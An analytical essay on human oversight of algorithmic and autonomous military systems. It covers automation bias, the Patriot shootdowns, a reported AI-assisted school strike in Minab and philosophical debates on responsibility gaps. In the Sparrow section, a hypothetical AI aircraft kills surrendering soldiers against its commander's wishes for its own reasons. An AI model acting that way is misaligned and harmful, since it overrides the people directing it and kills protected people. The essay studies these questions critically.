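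Skills can also fade when people leave the work to a machine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. If the result holds up, a reviewer who is competent when appointed may not stay competent.

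### Green's critique of oversight rules

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch bad outputs, though the evidence suggested that people could not do so reliably. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or borrowers would default, and they judged both the algorithm's accuracy and their own poorly.

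Overriding the machine can also do harm. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A rule that merely encourages reviewers to disagree more often would therefore not solve Green's problem.

His larger objection is that these policies can make matters worse. An agency that promises human oversight can more easily defend a tool it should never have bought, and when the tool fails, attention turns to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error. Green wants the agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to reject the plan.

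The best evidence that reviewers can control a decision comes from places where they caught errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found from the records that staff had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff had information that did not depend on the score, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's history. In a later study of the same office, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between black and white children in the rate of investigations. The workers' decisions reduced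 it to 9%.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI alone was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

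This evidence shows that human review can work, but it does not refute most of Green's policy proposal. Allegheny's staff did well because they had a separate source of information and the skill to use it. A legislator cannot create those conditions by writing "a human must review the output", and an agency that has them should be able to prove it before relying on them.

### Measuring the human share

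Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to quantify how much a person contributes. They use "responsibility" to mean causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on what happens. This is separate from whether the person deserves blame or is legally liable.

They define the human's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

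Z is the action that the whole system finally carries out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the machine takes, Yₐ is its analysis of them and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each possible action. An outcome as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The upper half of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know everything the machine measured, concluded and chose. The model assumes that only the human can be the source of that remainder. If the machine's output settles the action completely, the share is 0. If knowing the machine's output does not help at all in predicting the action, the share is 1.

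The previous section mentioned a loan officer who follows the score in 98 cases out of 100. Suppose that she handles 1,000 applications, that the software recommends refusing half of them, and that she formally makes every decision herself:

| | She refuses | She approves |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends refusal | 490 | 10 |
| Software recommends approval | 10 | 490 |

She refuses 500 applicants and approves 500, so H(Z) is exactly one bit. Once we know the recommendation, she follows it with probability 0.98 and departs from it with probability 0.02. The remaining entropy is

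−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.029 + 0.113 ≈ 0.14 bits

Her share is therefore about 14%, even though her signature is on every letter.

The 14% is an average over many decisions, so it does not apply to a single case. In the 20 cases where the officer departed from the software, she alone changed the result. The figure also does not measure the quality of her decisions. She would get the same 14% if she had studied every file and found 20 mistakes, or if she had pressed the wrong button 20 times. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%. A high share therefore does not prove good control, but a share near zero strongly suggests that the person adds little.

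Douer and Meyer model a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They describe the skill of both the machine and the operator by sensitivity, which is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. The operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is, and has her own source of information. Even so, her share drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and it is close to zero at three times. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is between 40% and 60% if their sensitivity is high, and between 60% and 80% if it is low.

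So the operator in this model loses influence even without automation bias, because it is sensible to defer to a better classifier. She regains some of it if she weighs the consequences differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if her threshold for firing differs from the machine's by more than a factor of ten. Her threshold might differ that much if she cared far more than the designers did about avoiding civilian deaths.

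In this model, a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share, since both receive the same information and both can make the final decision. But the model leaves out time, which is the biggest difference between the two arrangements. If time runs out before the operator acts, the weapon fires when the human is on the loop but not when the human is in it. Douer and Meyer also assume that conditions stay stable, which is unlikely on a battlefield. Their conclusion that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile" is well supported for cases where the machine's judgments are much more accurate than the operator's and reflect the same priorities. It is weaker where the operator has information that the machine lacks.

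### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the first shootdown.

On 23 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery picked it up on radar as it descended, and the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew had reason to think it was heading for them. The software's criteria were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but no answer came, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification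 mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

These soldiers had full authority to hold fire, but they lacked information, time and the right preparation. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to recognise false alarms. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so waiting must have seemed a poor option.

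Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped to draft Directive 3000.09, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby while the system was in automatic mode. By his account, an officer saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare and not knowing that the system would then fire by itself, which it did.

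The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory panel that later urged more use of autonomy, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, whose problems had already shown up in training, and poor information sharing between air-defence units. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators learned to trust the software. That design suited an attack by many missiles at once. In 2003, though, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. At that ratio, even a very low error rate was likely to result in a friendly death eventually. The panel recommended more operator oversight and control, but extra oversight would have done little to protect the Tornado unless the Patriot crew also had a working radio link and practice at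 doubting the display.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September, when the Los Angeles Times published *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

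The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike comes from officials involved in that investigation who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Many news outlets have repeated their account, but those reports are not independent confirmation.

According to these officials, the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images showed a wall and separate entrances by about 2017, and a football field in 2018. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. The New York Times had earlier found that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old in which the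 school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the football field visible in 2018, and nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy.

The military used AI through the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified which unit could best strike a target, and proposed how to do it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped reduce target work from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command personnel expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. No member of the teams that assess risks to civilians, which the Pentagon had cut, reviewed the site before the attack, according to the same article. It also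 includes Palantir's reply that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

If both statements are accurate, the officers were relying on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. This resembles automation bias, except that the officers seem to have trusted the absence of a warning more than anything the software reported. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

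Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed it on to Central Command. Bloomberg's sources later named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. These accounts could both be true if an old human error put the school on the target list and heavy reliance on software made people less likely to remove it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

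No public evidence establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it is not publicly known whether the school was among them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, maintains that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Nobody outside the investigation knows who approved this target, how long they had, what they saw on the screen, or whether anyone asked for a new image, so outsiders cannot tell whether the human review was real.

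For months, officials described the investigation as all but complete. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the inquiry was still going on, and it had published nothing by late November. Both houses of Congress have draft provisions that would require the department to hand over the report.

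### Faster than people can check

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one about every 86 seconds. That rate shows how much checking the military would have needed to do properly, though it doesn't measure the time anyone had to review a target, because many teams work in parallel and can prepare strikes beforehand. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The person approving a strike may have too little information or time, or no practical way to challenge the system's output.

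Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. That could be true of every strike in the war and still not answer the witnesses. The law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in the process, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). The military's new targeting doctrine foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor them, which would leave people even less time.

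The military argument from speed is weak in a case like Minab. The building could not move and had been on the list for years, so someone could have checked a recent photograph long before the war began. According to Bloomberg's sources, the compressed schedule came from an order for an overwhelming first assault, not from anything happening at the site.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, argues for human judgment by describing his own worst decision. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in Afghanistan. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were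 his. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them. But in close combat on the ground, he argues, a soldier has to infer what people intend, such as whether a child crouching by the road is hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks more data and computing power will not give a machine that ability.

His story does not show that humans judge better, because he had authority, experience and several sources of information and still got it wrong. He says that AI which compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. The machine would then be questioning the human, which is the reverse of what most oversight rules require. One firefight in 2009 also cannot settle what AI will be able to infer about a child at a roadside. The stronger part of his case is what he did afterwards. A commander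 could hold him to account for the decision because he had made it himself, on evidence he had weighed. An officer who approves a target in seconds from a list ranked by software can say the same words, but they may not be true.

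## Who deserves the blame when a machine made the decision?

People generally deserve blame only for what they could control, so an officer who approved a strike in seconds may not deserve the blame if it kills the wrong people, even if he claims responsibility for it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove sensibly and had the car checked regularly, she is not at fault for the damage.

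Some philosophers argue that machines that decide for themselves will cause harms that seem to call for blame, even though no person can fairly be blamed. They call this a responsibility gap. The gap concerns moral fault, and the law can partly avoid it because a court can sometimes make a manufacturer compensate victims without finding that anyone did wrong. But a bereaved family cannot learn from compensation who wronged them, or whether anyone did.

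### Machines that learn

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer in effect transfers control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. For Matthias, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts, are free to decide, and have suitable alternatives.

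A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that chooses its route using its own records of what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias tells a similar story about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor. In another, a robot pet that has learned to save battery power by galloping runs into a child. Many such machines learn by trial and error, so their makers cannot promise to remove the errors before the machines are put to use.

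He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control over some of their actions to be responsible for them.

In a footnote, Matthias rejects putting a human in the loop as a remedy. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but wherever such experts were available, nobody would need the program. This argument is too general, because hospitals also use AI to help doctors who are present. It is more convincing for missile defence, where machines are used because people are too slow.

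Much of Matthias's argument depends on machines that change while in use, but an army can freeze a weapon's software before deployment and test that version thousands of times. Its engineers still could not predict every decision, but they could estimate how often the weapon fails and in what conditions. Matthias also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, society bears the loss. Harms without a culprit are therefore not new, and anyone who defends the idea of a responsibility gap has to explain why some harms caused by machines call for blame when the loss of the rover does not.

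### Sparrow's aircraft

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, describes a case that does seem to call for blame. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI identified the soldiers correctly and understood its orders. It had reasons for the attack, but none that could justify it. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

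Sparrow argues roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it cannot either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. No other candidate is left, so it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

He bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He writes that we treat people like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to find someone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

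Programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but Sparrow gives two reasons why they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A weapon that learns and chooses may also do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

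The commander is a more natural candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk. Armies want to treat autonomous weapons the same way, and Sparrow agrees that this is reasonable for existing ones. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it. The officer would be punished for a decision he did not control.

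Sparrow argues that a machine can be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. The suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, sending it to war would no longer spare anyone, since its death would matter as much as a soldier's.

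He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for those decisions. He expects autonomous weapons to stay in this middle position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow also thought that keeping a human in the loop would solve the problem in the short to medium term, but that speed and jamming would eventually lead armies to drop the requirement. He added that a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire because an AI has marked an aircraft as hostile on her display, and if the label is wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, describe a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because drones flying with the pilot have classed it as a military target.

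### Recklessness, negligence and what they leave over

Critics of steps 2 and 3 point out that we can blame people for their own decisions about a machine without blaming them for the machine's decision. Devitt (2022) distinguishes two such faults. A reckless person foresees a harm and does nothing to prevent it, while a negligent person fails to consider a probable harm. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2018) argue that everyday ideas of fault like these are robust enough to deal with new technology.

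Sparrow does not say how his army tested the aircraft, and who is to blame depends partly on this. Suppose that engineers ran 200 simulations with surrendering soldiers, and the aircraft attacked the soldiers in three. A commander who had read the results and still sent it where soldiers were likely to surrender would be reckless. If nobody had run such a test, the officials who approved the aircraft would be negligent, since soldiers surrender in most wars. Either way, someone deserves serious blame. A warning that the weapon "may attack wrong targets" would not excuse the manufacturer if it knew about the three attacks.

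Suppose that the aircraft spared the soldiers in all of 10,000 realistic simulations, then killed forty of them in its first month of war. The programmers, the testers and the commander may all have taken every reasonable precaution. A real responsibility gap is most likely in a case like this. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there is no gap even here, because such harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators and others. They think the real task is to build machines whose risks are morally acceptable. On their view, these killings could be a terrible accident for which nobody is to blame.

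A defender of the gap can answer that an accident has no motive, whereas the aircraft recognised that the soldiers were surrendering and killed them to save the trouble of guarding them. But this answer makes step 4 harder to defend. If the aircraft had motives in the full sense, it starts to look like something we could blame. If it only had internal states that worked like motives, its attack looks more like a malfunction, even if it resembled murder from outside. Sparrow's argument works only if the machine is enough of an agent that the commander is not to blame for the attack, but not enough of one to be guilty itself.

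Child soldiers show that this middle position is possible, and that the people who recruit or use them can be blamed. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under fifteen or use them to fight. The International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga for this crime. A commander who knowingly sends out an armed agent that nobody can answer for may likewise deserve blame. Sparrow could accept this, since he wants armies not to use such weapons, but it makes it harder to say that nobody is to blame for the result.

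The gap's defenders have a better answer, which is about how much blame people deserve. A negligent tester is guilty of careless testing, a lesser wrong than deliberately killing forty prisoners. Even if every careless person gets the blame they deserve, nobody gets as much as a human pilot would have deserved. Responsibility can also be divided among many people, with an engineer, a supplier, a tester and an officer each adding a small risk that was reasonable on its own. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* raises a similar problem in hospitals, where committees and review boards share the hard decisions, and helping to cause an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it.

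Recklessness and negligence therefore cover most realistic cases, but they cover them with less blame than the act seems to deserve.

### Is there anything to fill?

Sven Nyholm thinks that many discussions wrongly treat the machine as acting alone. He describes the person and the machine as partners, where the person sets the goal, supervises the machine, and can stop it or have it changed. As Kneer and Christen note, we already hold supervisors responsible for some of what their subordinates do, and Nyholm extends this to machines. The comparison suits a company that monitors its self-driving cars and updates their software, but it suits an operator with four seconds to cancel a strike much less well, because she can't really supervise in that time. People who believe there is a responsibility gap can agree that supervisors are responsible when they really supervise, and say that the gap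 begins where supervision fails.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice in which we ask for reasons, judge character and impose sanctions, so if one of these does not fit, another may. After the bombing, investigators could demand an explanation from the manufacturer, and engineers could correct the aircraft or take it out of service. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) summarizes his position as holding that there is no gap to bridge once the concepts are clear. It also reports Christian List's proposal that an AI system might itself be responsible, as a company can be.

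Companies are a good counterexample to Sparrow's claim that whatever cannot suffer cannot be responsible. Courts convict and fine them, and few people find this senseless. But a company is made up of people who feel the fine, follow the trial and can change how the firm behaves. Taking an aircraft out of service protects the next group of prisoners, but it leaves the dead soldiers' families without anyone who can understand what he did to them. Tigard can show that some responses to the attack are useful, but he has more difficulty showing that any of them serves the purpose of blame.

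Peter Königs (2022) asks when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur and why they would matter if they did. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap which bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity which bothers nobody. That may be right about the words, but it doesn't tell us how bad a gap is compared with other things. Suppose that human pilots would unlawfully kill ten prisoners in a war and autonomous aircraft would kill two. Courts could try the pilots, but eight more people would be dead. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that gaps can arise and argue that the overall benefit may outweigh them. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He sees some good in some gaps, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it.

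This is a serious problem for Sparrow's first step. He would answer that we shouldn't trade respect for an enemy for fewer deaths. He also has an argument from consequences. If nobody can face trial for what a weapon does, armies have less reason to take care with it, so the number of deaths might rise above two. This second argument depends on how armies behave, and it supports strict liability rules as much as a ban.

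Some apparent responsibility gaps are gaps in knowledge. Someone may be at fault for the strike on the school in Minab, but outsiders cannot say who while the investigation remains secret. Herman Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two more precise ones, one about knowledge and one about control. The distinction is useful because publishing an investigation could close a gap in knowledge but not a gap in control, as in the case of the aircraft that passed 10,000 tests.

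### The wish to punish somebody

A responsibility gap might matter because of how people react to it. Danaher argued in 2016 that people are retributivists, who want to see someone suffer for a harm because that person deserves to. If robots cause more and more harm that nobody deserves punishment for, people will often want to punish someone when there is no one who deserves it. He called this mismatch a retribution gap.

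Danaher expected several bad effects. People might satisfy the wish to punish someone by punishing a programmer or user who had taken every precaution. Manufacturers might exploit that wish by steering blame towards the robot. If courts kept refusing to punish anyone, the public might lose trust in the law. Danaher, who is sympathetic to retributivism, also worried that its opponents would use the gap to argue for abandoning it, though people who think punishment should only prevent future harm might welcome that.

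Kneer and Christen tested part of this with Sparrow's case. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and analysed the answers of the 307 who passed an attention check, did not answer too fast and were native speakers. Everyone read that a General Smith had sent a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and that its pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants were told that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was, how causally responsible the pilot and the general each were for the deaths, and then how morally responsible each was.

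They judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions but assigned moral responsibility differently. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
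| General more responsible when the pilot was an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The AI pilot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Sparrow had written that we typically baulk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, but these participants mostly did not. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, though still less responsible than they held Woods for dropping the bomb. One passage in the paper's discussion describes people as partly excusing the general when he works with an AI, the opposite of the reported result. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions.

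Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher, because people assigned about as much responsibility as usual in a case where some philosophers think nobody deserves any. The support is partial, because they asked about responsibility, not punishment, and so did not measure whether anyone wanted the general or the machine to suffer. With about fifty people per version in each country, they could also have missed a modest difference in the combined ratings. Participants also read that EMEX2 could make its own decisions, which may have encouraged them to treat it as a person.

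The survey cannot show who deserves the blame, because a majority could be wrong. Sparrow would say that they are wrong about both the general and the machine. But the survey does suggest a practical danger for everyone in the debate. If people assign some of the responsibility to a machine that cannot answer for anything, they may blame a reckless general less than he deserves.

### Commanders and their orders

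In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow and argues that the chain of command can distribute responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. Military law is a good place to test this idea because armies have long had to decide when a superior is responsible for someone else's act.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if

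- the commander knew that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution
- the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

A commander can therefore be guilty of crimes he neither ordered nor wanted. But the doctrine does not make commanders answer for everything their troops do. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, of crimes his militia had committed in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had not properly assessed what measures he could have taken while far from his troops.

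Article 28 fits Sparrow's aircraft badly because it requires that the subordinate forces commit a crime, and under the statute only a human being can do so. On a literal reading, then, the commander has not failed to prevent a crime. Prosecutors would have to treat the aircraft as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it. They would then normally have to prove that he meant to kill surrendering soldiers or knew that this would happen in the ordinary course of events, which is much harder than proving that he should have known. A commander could therefore go free for carelessness that would send him to prison if his subordinates were human.

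States could correct this by extending the doctrine to autonomous weapons, and its main ideas would carry over. What a commander "should have known" would depend on test results and the records of earlier missions. Preventive measures would include limits on where and for how long the weapon operates, with more supervision near civilians, as in a proposal Devitt describes. After a first attack on surrendering soldiers, the commander would have to ground the aircraft, preserve its data and report what happened. If he sent it out again unchanged, few people would see a gap in responsibility.

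But a new legal duty would not by itself make anyone morally at fault. If the commander could not realistically have discovered the defect, convicting him would close the gap by punishing someone who does not deserve it. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) warns that the nearest human operator may be the wrong person to hold liable. Sparrow had the same worry about commanders, and concluded that these weapons are unfair either to their victims or to the officer held responsible for them.

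The law on superior orders determines when a subordinate is responsible for a crime he was ordered to commit. In 1921 a German court convicted two naval officers who had helped fire on lifeboats from the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* on their captain's orders. The judges held that everyone knew such an order was illegal. Article 33 of the Rome Statute keeps this approach. A subordinate who commits a crime under orders remains responsible unless three conditions all hold: he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence matters mainly for war crimes. It would not help a pilot whose general ordered him to bomb surrendering soldiers.

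When the subordinate is a machine, nobody needs this defence, because nobody can put the machine on trial. A general who ordered the bombing would have used a weapon to commit murder. But Article 33 also gives soldiers a strong reason to refuse criminal orders, which can save lives. A machine will refuse such an order only if its makers have managed to build it that way. In Sparrow's own case, nobody ordered the killing, so there was no order to refuse. The only difficulty there is the commander's duty to prevent the killing.

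People can carry out some of that duty in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrows an idea from medicine, where patients sign directives about their treatment in case they later cannot decide. A commander would study an autonomous system in advance and sign an "advance control directive" that authorises certain actions in certain conditions. Simulations would slow down fast decisions, such as a response to a cyberattack, so that the commander could think about each one. The signature would then mean more than a click on "approve". The directive would help less with behaviour that nobody foresaw, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

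### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to tell whether a person is in control of a machine that doesn't depend on the person's position. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so he is not in control in this sense. Someone who decides by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because he has adopted that method. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to people and machines acting together and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

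The first is **tracking**, which requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, as the relevant people see them, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, the system's behaviour would have to change too. Good results don't prove that a system does this. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow. Snow appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so the classifier would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

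The second is **tracing**, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This person may have acted long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

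The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the military will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. Together the two groups have all the necessary knowledge, but no individual meets the tracing condition, so the philosophers conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

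Sparrow's case comes out differently depending on what the people around the aircraft knew and wanted:

| Version of the case | Tracking | Tracing | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander wanted no prisoners and knew the aircraft would take none | Met | Met | The commander, for the killings |
| The commander wanted prisoners spared but ignored tests in which the aircraft attacked them | Not met | Met | The commander, for recklessness |
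| The engineers knew of the danger but left it to a commander who trusted the aircraft too much | Not met | Not met | Perhaps nobody fully |
| An operator approved the strike in five seconds because her screen read "hostile column" | Not met | Not met, unless someone else qualifies | Hardly the operator |

In the first version, the commander has meaningful control and uses it to commit a war crime. Control in this sense makes it possible to blame someone, but it does not make the weapon behave well. In the second and third versions, the aircraft correctly recognises the surrender but does not respond to it as the commander would.

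The operator in the last version is a human in the loop, since the aircraft could not have fired without her approval. She would have refused if she had known about the surrender, but the screen did not show it, so her reasons had no effect on the outcome. Nobody had taught her what the label could miss, either. Her approval therefore meets neither condition, so having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control.

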